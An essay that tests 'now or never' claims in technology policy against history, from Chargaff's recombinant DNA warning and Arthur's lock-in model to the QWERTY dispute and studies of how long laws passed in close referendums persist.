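# Were critical windows in technology policy real? Lock-in claims tested against history

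## What a now-or-never claim says, and how history can test it

A window claim is a claim that a choice is open now, will close by some point, and will then be very hard to reopen. People who want a new technology governed often make such claims. They made them about recombinant DNA (genes from one organism spliced into another), chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs (gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators), nuclear weapons tests, genetically modified crops and the technical standards of the internet, and many now make them about artificial intelligence. Waiting for better evidence does little harm if a choice will stay open, but if it won't, waiting may settle the choice permanently. The older claims were made decades ago, so at least some of their predictions can now be checked against what happened.

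### A letter about bacteria

In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote to the journal *Science* about experiments that used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* as a host for foreign DNA. According to the magazine forum (2015), he thought scientists had twice mistreated a nucleus and crossed a line they should have feared, first by splitting the atom and then by working out the chemistry of heredity. The US National Institutes of Health had taken on writing safety guidelines for the experiments, but Chargaff thought this missed the point. He reprinted the whole letter in *The Sun and the Death* (1978), a chapter of his memoir *Heraclitean Fire*.

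He wrote that people can stop splitting the atom, visiting the moon, or using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life." A viable *E. coli* cell carrying DNA spliced in from a higher organism would outlive its makers and their grandchildren. He wanted a moratorium first. After that he suggested a ban on host bacteria that live in people, a licensing authority that truly represented the population, a federal monopoly on genetic engineering, and eventually a single site for all of the research. He thought stopping was urgent, but of the research itself he wrote, "There is no hurry, there is no hurry whatever."

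### Three parts, each of which can fail

Chargaff's warning contains the three parts of any window claim: the choice is open now, it will close at some point, and after that reversal will be impossible or very difficult. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, so it is a mistake to accept or reject all three together, as people tend to do.

A now-or-never claim assumes that the window is still open. Chargaff hoped that Congress would step in, so he must have thought there was still something to decide. Yet in the same letter he described researchers who were already putting animal DNA into bacterial plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on). By 1978 he was writing that "the irrevocable process was started before there was even time for an alert". On that account, the window had closed before anyone raised the alarm. He could have been right about the danger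 and its permanence and still have been too late. His warning could then support limiting the damage or preventing the next such step, which is a different policy from a moratorium meant to keep the first organism from existing.

The deadline is harder to identify. Chargaff tied it to an event, the construction of a viable cell, and gave no date. If construction was enough to close the choice, the deadline had arguably passed. If the choice closed only when a cell escaped and thrived outside the laboratory, it might have stayed open for years while researchers worked behind containment. Chargaff argued that containment would fail ("What is inside will be outside") and that bacteria swap genes in the gut. Those predictions about bacteria and laboratories can be wrong even if the choice really is open and an established organism is beyond recall.

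The claim of irreversibility can also be wrong on its own. A government may choose in time, regret its choice, and reverse it without much trouble. For Chargaff's bacteria, the equivalent would be strains that died out by themselves. But he also lists aerosols as reversible, and although people can stop using them, the propellant gas already sprayed stays in the air. Much of the confusion about windows comes from treating stopping an activity as the same as undoing its effects.

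### Path dependence and lock-in

In economics and political science, path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events. Lock-in is its strongest form, in which an earlier choice persists because leaving it costs too much, even if people would now choose differently.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a standard example of both path dependence and lock-in. Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Britain settled its "gauge war" by a political decision, the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped the adoption of a single one. A different Act or a different outcome to the war might have led to a different standard gauge, which is path dependence. The winning gauge then became hard to replace, which is lock-in. Jedlička attributes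 such lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, routine and sometimes small accidents.

But the American half of the story is also evidence against lock-in, because railroads abandoned the losing gauges even though those had track and rolling stock too. An installed base, meaning the equipment and users already committed to a standard, makes leaving expensive but not impossible. Economists have formal models of when the expense becomes prohibitive.

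Under the last clause of the definition, "even if people would now choose differently", a law that has stood for fifty years because most people still like it is not locked in. To show lock-in, one has to find people who want to abandon an arrangement but would find it too hard, or who tried and failed.

Lock-in also comes in kinds, and they behave differently:

- **Physical lock-in** is the persistence of a thing in the world, such as a gas in the atmosphere or a released organism. No vote removes it. People can clean it up, if they know how, or wait for it to decay.
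- **Technical lock-in** is the persistence of a standard because users and equipment depend on it. The obstacle is switching cost, which includes the cost of getting everyone else to move as well.
- **Institutional lock-in** is the persistence of a law, treaty or agency because changing it needs agreement that is hard to get. What counts is how many veto players there are (people or bodies whose agreement a change requires) and whether a revision procedure sets out in advance how the rule can change.

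A case can show one kind of lock-in without another. A gas can linger for decades under a treaty that governments tighten every few years. An engineering standard can outlast every official who approved it, even if no law requires it. Chargaff's letter mixes the kinds, as window claims typically do. He feared physical lock-in but proposed institutional remedies: a new authority, a federal monopoly, and a single site. If Congress had adopted them, they might also have been hard to undo, even if the bacteria had proved harmless. So we can't judge whether the window was real in any of these episodes until we say what was supposed to persist.

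### Steering early, knowing late

The general case for acting early has two well-known statements, both from 1980. One is in *The Social Control of Technology*, by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that early in a technology's life people can still steer it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage and complain that scholars cite this "dilemma of control" far more often than they engage with Collingridge's arguments. Much of his work concerned ways to keep decisions correctable, and he did not conclude that control was hopeless.

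The other statement is by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that choice is widest the very first time people introduce an instrument, system or technique. Choices then become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit", and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) gives this passage as the reason for studying early US Senate hearings on AI.

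Scholars often treat the two statements as equivalent, but Winner's is much stronger because it says that flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes, whereas Collingridge says only that control becomes costly and slow. If a country spends fifteen years and a great deal of money getting out of an early choice, that confirms Collingridge's claim and contradicts Winner's.

Collingridge's dilemma only partly supports people who make window claims. They accept its second half, that control gets harder over time. They reject its first half, that early on we know too little about a technology to control it well, or at least claim an exception, since they say they already know enough to act. Sometimes they do, but the dilemma they cite as a reason to act quickly is also a reason to doubt that they know what to do.

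In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety cases to see how well the dilemma has held up. He considers the extreme version, in which adequate control is never possible, "clearly refuted by historical experience", but he finds the underlying tension real and widespread. In his account of ordinary pollution, control got easier with time, which is the reverse of what a window claim predicts. Advocates of control often lost the first round or two and won later. As a source of pollution grew, its harm became easier to demonstrate, and meanwhile engineers showed that controls were feasible at moderate cost. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone started to clean them up.

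Parson counts late control as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change while regulators catch up. Either would be a form of physical lock-in, and the case for hurrying is strongest where that is a risk.

He also found that the slowest and most contentious cases had less to do with new technologies than with newly discovered ways of doing harm, often by products already in large-scale use, such as CFCs. This is a problem for Winner's picture as a guide to action, because if nobody suspects a harm until the product is in wide use, the moment of widest choice has already passed.

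### Windows that come back

Political scientists use the word "window" in a different sense, and people often confuse the two. Their sense comes from John Kingdon's 1984 study of how issues reached the agenda of the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that three things have to coincide before policy changes much: people pay attention to a problem, a workable solution already exists, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. The three usually coincide only briefly before attention shifts elsewhere, and most windows close unused.

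This kind of window closes when attention fades, even if the technology has not changed, and it can reopen if attention returns. Some of these windows open on a timetable. Hudson, in *Policy Windows*, quotes Zahariadis's distinction between recurrent windows, such as elections and budget negotiations, and episodic ones that judges or natural catastrophes force open. A few windows are unlikely to recur, such as the one German reunification opened for privatisation in that country.

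A one-time window of the kind Chargaff had in mind closes instead because the earlier choice has become too hard to reverse, whoever is in office and however much they care. An advocate with a bill ready has a strong incentive to blur this difference. "Now or never" may be true of that bill in that session of the legislature without being true of the technology.

A missed political window becomes a missed one-time window if, say, attention takes fifteen years to return and a bad standard spreads in the meantime. A historical test should therefore check whether governments returned to the subject later, and whether they could still do what they could have done before. Saying that "the window closed" is weak evidence, partly because the term is loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report a common criticism that studies in Kingdon's tradition fail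 to define and measure their key concepts consistently.

Historians and economists use a related concept on a larger scale, the "critical juncture". *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells the textbook example, from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population and made labour scarce. Lords in the East held wages down and serfdom grew stronger there, while lords in the West did not and feudalism weakened. Scholars identified this juncture centuries afterwards. Someone who makes a window claim has the much harder task of spotting the window at the time and saying which choice matters.

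### The test

Recombinant DNA, CFCs, nuclear test bans, GM crops and internet standards are all old enough to face the same four questions:

1. Who made the claim, what did they expect to close, and by when?
2. What did people later change, how long did it take them, and what did it cost?
3. What never changed, and did anyone seriously try to change it?
4. What does the best evidence suggest about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the early choice gone the other way?

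Cost here includes money, years of delay, and concessions to whoever could block the change. The most useful evidence for the counterfactual is usually a country or industry that faced the same choice at about the same time and chose differently, followed by models. The recollections of people involved in the decision are also worth having, but those people often have a stake in the window having been real.

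The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A window was *real* if the choice was open, closed roughly when the claimants expected, and was then impossible or very hard to reverse. It was *partly real* if only part of the prediction held, for example if the gas stayed but the law changed, or if the choice closed twenty years late. It was *false* if the choice had already closed when the claim was made, if nothing closed, or if people later reversed course without much difficulty. A claim is *untestable* if it set no deadline, if nobody has tried to reverse the choice, or if no comparison exists.

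Claims should be tested as they were worded. A slow, expensive reversal refutes a claim that something can "never" be reversed, but not a claim that it can be reversed "only at great cost". Some claims also combine a testable part with an untestable one. A microbiologist can check Chargaff's prediction that the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory, but nothing that happens could contradict his remark a few lines later, "The worst is that we shall never know".

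### What five famous cases can't settle

These five cases were chosen because they are famous, which is a poor way to draw a sample. They became famous because the warnings were loud or because the institutions that followed were large enough to attract historians. A window claim that was forgotten after its deadline passed and nothing happened had little chance of being included. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of window claims are true, but we can use them to study how a choice closed or stayed open, and what it took to reopen it.

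Hindsight is a subtler problem, because once a treaty has lasted for decades, its survival looks inevitable and the alternatives look weaker than they did to the people who argued for them. Taking the deadline from documents written at the time helps somewhat, but it doesn't help with the counterfactual, which researchers always have to reconstruct afterwards.

A warning can look foolish twenty years later because people believed it and took precautions that prevented the disaster. This is the reverse of the self-fulfilling prophecy Jedlička describes, in which depositors who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Parson encounters this problem with recombinant DNA. Researchers paused their work, experts assessed the danger, the work resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. That may have been good management, but Parson concedes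 that it may also have been a matter of "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". A third possibility is that the danger never existed.

All three histories look the same from outside. The best chance of telling them apart is to look at what happened where people ignored the warning, or after they relaxed the precautions. If nothing went wrong in those cases either, the danger was probably smaller than the claimants feared. Even that is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, since a few decades may be too short for one to happen.

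## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse: the models

Most claims that a technology will "lock in" rest, explicitly or implicitly, on a model by the economist Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes two technologies that compete for buyers and each improve as more people adopt them. In the model, random early events can commit the whole market to one technology, even if it is the worse one, and ordinary taxes and subsidies then do little to change the result. The article has over 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

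### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the article, already contains the basic setup. Each buyer's old machine has worn out, so the buyer must choose technology A or B immediately and then keep it. Half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism easy to follow. A-leaning buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and B-leaning buyers value B at 10 and A at 8. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next buyer, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience, or because there are more people to connect with. (A railway, to take the example in *Path Dependence*, gains more from a track gauge if more connecting railways use it.)

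At first everyone buys what they like, and the lead moves back and forth like a running count of heads and tails. Suppose A, by luck, gets 21 buyers ahead. To the next B-leaning buyer, B is worth 10 plus its bonus, while A is worth 8 plus a bonus that is 2.1 larger, so A is worth 0.1 more. From then on every buyer picks A, whatever their taste, and each purchase lengthens the lead. B-leaning buyers are indifferent at a lead of exactly 20, so any larger lead is permanent. B was equally likely to get 21 ahead first. On average, one side reaches that lead after a little over 400 buyers, and a lead of 10 already gives A about a three-in-four chance of winning.

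To break a lead of 100, B must overcome a bonus for A that is larger than its own by 10. Counting only that difference, a B-leaning buyer gets 18 from A and 10 from B, so B must improve by more than 8 to win back even these buyers. An A-leaning buyer gets 20 from A and 8 from B, and will switch only if B improves by more than 12. If B improves by between 8 and 12, either technology could still win, with even odds at exactly 10.

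When A's lead was 21, any improvement above 0.1 would have reopened the contest. At a lead of 1,000, the improvement would have to exceed 98. So in this model, reversal requires no improvement up to a certain point, after which the required improvement rises steadily with every sale. This is closer to Collingridge's view that control becomes costly than to Winner's view that flexibility vanishes.

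A subsidy for B works the same way as an improvement to B. Arthur warned that a government trying to keep both technologies in use is on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy does nothing for the excluded technology and a large subsidy can drive out the dominant one.

The model is less useful for predicting when the window will close. It closes when one technology's lead gets large enough, and how many years that takes depends on luck and on how fast people buy. Early on, an observer who knows every buyer's preferences can be confident that the market will lock in to one technology, but can't say which.

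The result also depends on the bonus continuing to grow. If it stopped at 1.5, it could never outweigh a difference in taste of 2, and the two technologies would share the market indefinitely. Arthur recognised this case and gave the example of two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, which coexisted into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. In his model, buyers also can't wait, make agreements with one another, or run both technologies at once, though many networks have run both during the internet's move to a new address format, IPv6.

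### The keyboard that was supposed to prove it

Arthur showed that a market can lock in a bad technology. For years the favourite evidence that markets actually do so was the typewriter keyboard, an example made famous by the economic historian Paul David. The QWERTY layout came out of attempts to stop the metal typebars of an early machine from jamming. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) estimated that the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival manufacturers were soon selling other layouts, one of which he considered more sensible. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY, just as new mechanisms were removing the engineering reason for it.

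David explained this by three conditions:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was worth more to an office if the available typists had learned its layout.
- **Economies of scale.** As more offices and typists chose a layout, it became cheaper for others to use.
- **Quasi-irreversibility of investment.** Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas a manufacturer could cheaply rearrange its keys. So manufacturers adapted to the typists.

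In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), Paul David concluded that competition had driven the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the *wrong system*". The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came largely from a rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists retrained on the rival layout became efficient enough to repay the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

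The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made their main case against the QWERTY story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and retold it for a wider audience in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason. After several major libraries failed to produce the Navy study, they found a copy at Dvorak International, an organisation based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

The retraining experiment was poor evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was better than QWERTY. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 words a minute to 56, while eighteen given further training on QWERTY went from 29 to about 37. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests, instead of using only the first, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost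 in half. The report also did not explain how the experimenters had chosen the typists, and a later investigator, Earle Strong, said that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had run the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test for the US General Services Administration, which published it in 1956. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of Dvorak training, at four hours a day, just to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Twenty people are too few to show which layout is better in general, but the result makes the ten-day claim very hard to believe. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that, if the claim were true, retraining would have returned 2,200 percent a year. That also makes the claim very hard to believe, since it would be odd for no employer with a large typing pool to have retrained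 its typists.

They also point out that few computer users change layouts, even though retraining is almost the only obstacle. This is less decisive than it sounds, because retraining is the obstacle David emphasised.

### Which mistakes could anyone have avoided?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, which is the only correctable error, people knew or could have known of a better choice and had a feasible way to get it, but did not.

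Someone who makes a window claim, such as "act now or be stuck with the wrong choice", is predicting an error of the third degree. If the choice turns out badly for reasons that were unknowable at the time, the window may have been real, but nobody could have told people which option to choose.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that errors of the third degree are rare in markets, because anyone who sees the better option can make money from it. They tested this on an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B is better once enough people adopt it. Suppose the two technologies are towns competing for firms, and that 100 firms will eventually come. A landowner who held all of town B could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract the first firms, and so could outbid the owner of town A, who could spend no more than 1,450.

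It's a good answer for things that somebody owns. But Arthur had assumed technologies open to everyone. No single owner collects the gains from a better railway gauge, a public safety rule or an open internet protocol, so the person who sees the error may have no way to profit from correcting it.

Home video recorders were the other popular example of lock-in, but a poor one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still lists the VHS format, along with QWERTY, as an inferior technology that won. But according to Liebowitz and Margolis, Sony's rival Betamax format had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with a longer recording time and was outselling Betamax within months, so Betamax's early lead had not locked in the market.

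David later replied that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that the three degrees are of limited use at best for studying it. His reply defends the general idea but makes QWERTY's inferiority less important to it. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thought the dispute still depended on whether anyone could have remedied the error beforehand, and that a recent defence of David had not answered that question.

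Opinion on the keyboard itself has moved further from David's view. In 2011, Kay still thought the evidence he presented in *Separating Myth from Probability* strongly supported David and Arthur's view that QWERTY was path dependent. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue instead that QWERTY was a near-optimal design for the early machines, where neighbouring typebars were liable to jam. In a Mark Twain book of 145,000 words, pairs of letters on adjacent typebars occur only 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay consider any advantage of other layouts on modern keyboards minor at best.

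QWERTY's merits as a design for 1873 don't by themselves explain why the layout outlasted the machine by a century. QWERTY may well be a case of first-degree path dependence, in which an early choice persists but does no harm. But it has failed as proof that markets lock in serious, avoidable mistakes. This doesn't refute Arthur's model, which never depended on the keyboard, but anyone who uses the model to predict a harmful lock-in needs better evidence than QWERTY.

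### Is politics stickier than the market?

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lacked empirical support in markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that lock-in should be stronger in politics than in markets.

A dissatisfied citizen can't switch policies alone, as a customer can switch brands, but needs many other people to help change the law for everyone. The winners of one political contest can also use public authority to help themselves in the next, by rewriting electoral rules or by funding an agency whose staff and clients will defend it. Politics has no equivalent of profit and loss, so voters often can't tell whether a policy is failing or who is to blame, and an ineffective ministry doesn't go bankrupt.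 Politicians facing an election give less weight to benefits that will arrive in twenty years. Some rules are hard to change because their designers made them that way to bind their successors.

Public pensions show how an early choice can become hard to reverse. Where today's workers pay for today's pensioners, switching to a system in which each generation saves for itself means one generation must pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. Even people who would have preferred that system at the start may now vote to keep the one they have, and an entrepreneur can't buy the better system and sell it to them.

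The main objection is that losers in politics don't go away. People eventually discard a losing product such as Betamax, but a party that loses a vote keeps its members, donors and grievance. Kathleen Thelen, another political scientist, has argued that people disadvantaged by an institution may wait for conditions to change, or work within it toward ends its founders would have opposed. Herman Schwartz has questioned the borrowing from economics more broadly. According to the summary in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG)'s *Path dependence*, he holds that forces like those in the economic models are not pervasive in politics, where people use power strategically.

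Legislatures can also make everyone switch at once, which the buyers in Arthur's model cannot do. Swedish drivers all moved from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967 because the law required it. If a bad standard persists mainly because no user wants to be the first to leave, a law may be the easiest way to replace it.

Pierson gives good reasons to expect that bad policies will last longer than public opinion alone would suggest, but his argument doesn't establish that they will last indefinitely. How long they last depends heavily on how many veto players there are and whether the losers stay organised. Researchers can measure how long laws survive.

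### Acting before the facts are in

Whether to act before anyone knows if a technology is harmful is a separate question. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, published the basic result on it in 1974, with projects that would permanently destroy a natural environment in mind. If one option is irreversible and better information is coming, a planner who compares average costs and benefits without allowing for that information will choose the irreversible option too often. The reversible option has extra value because the planner can still use what they learn. An irreversible choice can still be right, but its expected advantage has to exceed that extra value.

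Suppose a restriction on a new technology costs 10 in each of two periods. There is a 15 percent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case leaving it unrestricted does permanent damage worth 100. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether it is harmful.

A government that acts now loses 10 immediately. If the technology proves harmful, which has a probability of 0.15, the government keeps the restriction and loses another 10. Otherwise, it lifts the restriction. Its expected loss is 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 11.5. A government that waits loses nothing if the technology is harmless, but if it is harmful, the government learns this too late to prevent the damage of 100. Its expected loss is 0.15 × 100 = 15, so acting now is the better choice.

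Now suppose that the danger and its probability are the same as before, but nobody can lift the restriction once it is in place. Acting then costs 20 whatever the government learns, while waiting costs 15, so waiting is better.

Finally, suppose that the harm costs only 20 in the first period and that a restriction can then stop it. Waiting costs the government 20 for the harm and 10 for the late restriction, but only if the technology is harmful. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, which is lower than the expected cost of acting early under either kind of rule.

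| Situation | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, rule can be lifted | 11.5 | 15 | Act now |
| Permanent harm, rule cannot be lifted | 20 | 15 | Wait |
| Harm can be stopped, rule can be lifted | 11.5 | 4.5 | Wait |
| Harm can be stopped, rule cannot be lifted | 20 | 4.5 | Wait |

The case for acting now is stronger if the harm is permanent and weaker if the rule is. Advocates of a restriction tend to stress the permanence of the harm, while their opponents stress the permanence of the rule, and both can appeal to the same theorem. The last change to the example made the harm smaller as well as stoppable, but the smaller size doesn't fully explain the result. With a rule that can be lifted, waiting would still be better for any first-period harm below about 67.

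The probability of harm also matters, but only over a narrow range. When the harm is permanent, a rule that can be lifted is worth adopting if the chance of harm is above about 11 percent, while a rule that can't be lifted is worth adopting only if the chance is above 20 percent. Between those figures, two people could agree about the danger and still disagree about the policy, because they disagree about whether the government would ever repeal the rule.

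The example assumes that people learn the truth whether or not the restriction is in force. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that this is often false, since some harms become visible only when a technology is in wide use. If the restriction prevents people from learning the truth, the government knows no more in the second period than it did at the start. It must then either keep bearing the cost of the restriction or take the original gamble after all. The best plan that starts with a restriction now costs 20, compared with 15 for waiting, so waiting is again the better choice. Allowing small trials under the restriction avoids part of this problem, provided the trials can't cause the permanent harm themselves.

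In practice, it is seldom certain whether a rule will be lifted. Suppose there is some chance that the government would lift the restriction if the technology proved harmless. With permanent harm and the original numbers, the expected cost of acting is 20 minus 8.5 times that chance. This is lower than the cost of waiting, 15, only if the chance is above about 59 percent. Officials would therefore have to be more likely than not to repeal the rule, and a clause allowing them to do so isn't enough to ensure that.

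## How long laws last once they pass

The restriction in the last example was worth adopting early only if officials were more than about 59 percent likely to lift it once it proved unnecessary. Repeal rates alone can't show whether real governments meet that standard, since many laws survive because people still want them. They also can't show how much difference an early victory made, since a policy that lost might have passed ten years later anyway. Measuring that difference requires comparing policies that won with similar ones that lost.

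The economist Zach Freitas-Groff made that comparison in his 2023 job-market paper, the one a new economics PhD shows to prospective employers. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, he traced the history of more than 800 US state policies that went to close referendums after 1900. In each, the vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually 50 percent.

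### Close votes as an experiment

Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by focusing on votes near the pass mark. A measure that got 50.4 percent had almost the same support as one that got 49.6 percent. Which of them became law was close to random, since rain on polling day could have reversed the results.

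Researchers plot a later outcome, such as whether the policy is in force after forty years, against each proposal's share of the vote. They fit one line to the proposals that failed and another to those that passed. If public support were all that mattered, the two lines would meet at the pass mark, so any gap between them there is the effect of passing.

The method works only if the two sides are alike near the pass mark and nobody can manipulate which side a vote lands on. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, checked both conditions when they applied it to town votes on preserving open land. In the census data, towns that narrowly passed a measure resembled towns that narrowly rejected one, and the results did not bunch suspiciously just above the pass mark. A conventional comparison of the towns that passed measures with those that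 rejected them gave answers that differed by a factor of about ten.

### A hundred years on

Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies were adopted in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but the gap largely stopped narrowing after that.

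In round numbers, about 80 of every 100 policies that narrowly pass will be in force a century later, compared with about 40 of every 100 that narrowly fail. If passing never makes a policy less likely to exist later, then of 100 policies that each face a vote too close to call, about 40 will be in force in a century whether they pass or fail, about 20 will be absent either way, and the other 40 will be in force only if they pass.

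These numbers give a rough test of two familiar warnings. Supporters of a measure often say that if they lose this vote, they will never get the policy. Of the 80 policies that would have lasted after a win, half arrive anyway, so the supporters are right about half the time. Opponents say that if the measure passes, they will never get rid of it. Sixty policies would be absent after a defeat, and 40 of those are still in force a century after a win, so the opponents are right about two-thirds of the time. ("Never" here means within a hundred years.)

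Only about 20 of every 100 narrowly passed laws had been repealed after a century. With a 20 percent chance of repeal, acting early in the last section's example would cost 18.3, compared with 15 for waiting. But this overstates the cost of acting early, because the 80 surviving laws include some that worked well and that people had good reason to keep. The example should use the repeal rate for restrictions that turned out to be pointless, which Freitas-Groff did not estimate.

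The 100-year figure also has a thinner basis than the others. In a 2023 study, only votes held by about 1923 can have a hundred-year record, so the figure comes from the politics of the early twentieth century. Freitas-Groff thinks a narrow win probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time a policy is in place. A gap of a little over 40 points, sustained for a century, accounts for only 40 or 50 of those years, and the rest is extrapolation. Still, the observed part alone makes five years look far too low, though people who estimate the value of a political campaign often assume that a win brings the policy forward by about that much.

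### Why few people go back

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that attention fades. A policy tends to reach the ballot when unusually many people care about it. Interest then falls back to its usual level, which is low for most policies, so the losing side has trouble finding allies for a repeal or a second attempt. A summary of his dissertation, Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, calls this "time-varying political interest".

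If he is right, policies that hold the public's interest should persist less. Policies that directly affected more people did persist less, as did those that had more news coverage before the election cycle. The difference was not large, though, and much of the case for fading attention therefore depends on ruling out other explanations.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that laws last because they are too trivial for anyone to bother removing. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on public finances, but neither measure predicted persistence. Obsolete laws don't explain the result either. The effect grew when he excluded them, because legislatures often repeal such laws. The difficulty of getting a measure onto a state's ballot also mattered little.

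The most important rival explanation is that policies build their own support, as Pierson's theory suggests. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies gained support over time. He found weak evidence that some policies led to stronger versions of themselves or provoked a backlash, but he looked only for effects on the same policy. If a ban on one farming practice helped a different animal-welfare law to pass, his data would not show it.

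Which explanation is right matters for window claims, because a law can persist without being locked in. Anyone who wants to repeal a law that lasts because its beneficiaries defend it must overcome their opposition. But if a law lasts because nobody is thinking about it, a small, determined group may be able to reopen the question at any time.

Freitas-Groff opened his paper with an example that fits the rival explanation better. Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Two State Tax Systems Have (and Haven’t) Shaped Metro Portland* (2012) describes those choices. Oregon adopted its tax in 1930, and Washington's voters overwhelmingly approved one in 1932. The states ended up different because Washington's Supreme Court threw out its tax by a single vote, five to four, and the legislature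 turned to a sales tax instead.

That is a good example of a small event with long consequences, but Washington voters kept considering the issue and rejected a state income tax seven more times, by KUOW's count. In Oregon, proposing a sales tax became "something close to political blasphemy", according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Voters in each state may have grown attached to the system they had, or they may have suspected that they would end up paying both taxes. Either way, inattention is an unlikely explanation for the repeated defeats. One pair of states can't outweigh 800 policies, but it suggests that fading attention does not fully explain why the most disputed policies last.

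### Losers who try again

Defeat looks much less final in the land-preservation study. Gill and colleagues used a database of 1,640 referendums that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012 on whether to borrow or raise taxes to protect open land. Within five years of a vote, towns where the measure had narrowly failed held 0.472 more referendums than towns where it had narrowly passed, and approved 0.284 more. Most of the gap in referendums held, about 0.3, appeared within the first year.

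They conclude that nearly half of the losing towns try again and that over a quarter eventually succeed. The figures don't quite establish that, because they are differences between the averages for losing and winning towns, and a single town can vote several times. The winners also affect the gap, since a town that has just approved money for land has less reason to ask for more. They acknowledge in a note that the method can't distinguish losers voting more from winners voting less.

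When a measure failed by less than 10 points, the second attempt did 10.7 points better on average. Voters may warm to an idea they have seen before. But a town with an unusually bad result would tend to do better the next time even if nobody had changed their mind, and campaigners presumably try again more often where they expect to win.

Even so, the towns that lost their first vote never reached, on average, the conservation funding of the towns that won theirs. The database also doesn't show whether a second vote concerned the same land. If a developer built on a farm between the votes, the town could no longer conserve it by voting again. Losing the first vote may therefore have caused physical lock-in, even though the political decision was reversible.

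The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Gill and colleagues followed towns for five years, and over that period the losing proposals in Freitas-Groff's study were also catching up with those that passed. His longer record shows that the catching up then slows, and many losing proposals had still not passed after a century.

Freitas-Groff's estimate of 40 points already allows for those later attempts, so it understates how much a win matters to a campaign that will get only one chance. Suppose, for simplicity, that a narrow defeat leads to one extra later win in every three cases, and that a later win is worth as much as an early one. If the full effect of a win is E, the measured gap is E minus a third of E, so a gap of 40 points implies a full effect of 60. His more careful version of this calculation also gives around 60, and it too assumes that a win has the same effect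 on every attempt. The case for "now or never" is therefore stronger if nobody else is likely to take up the cause.

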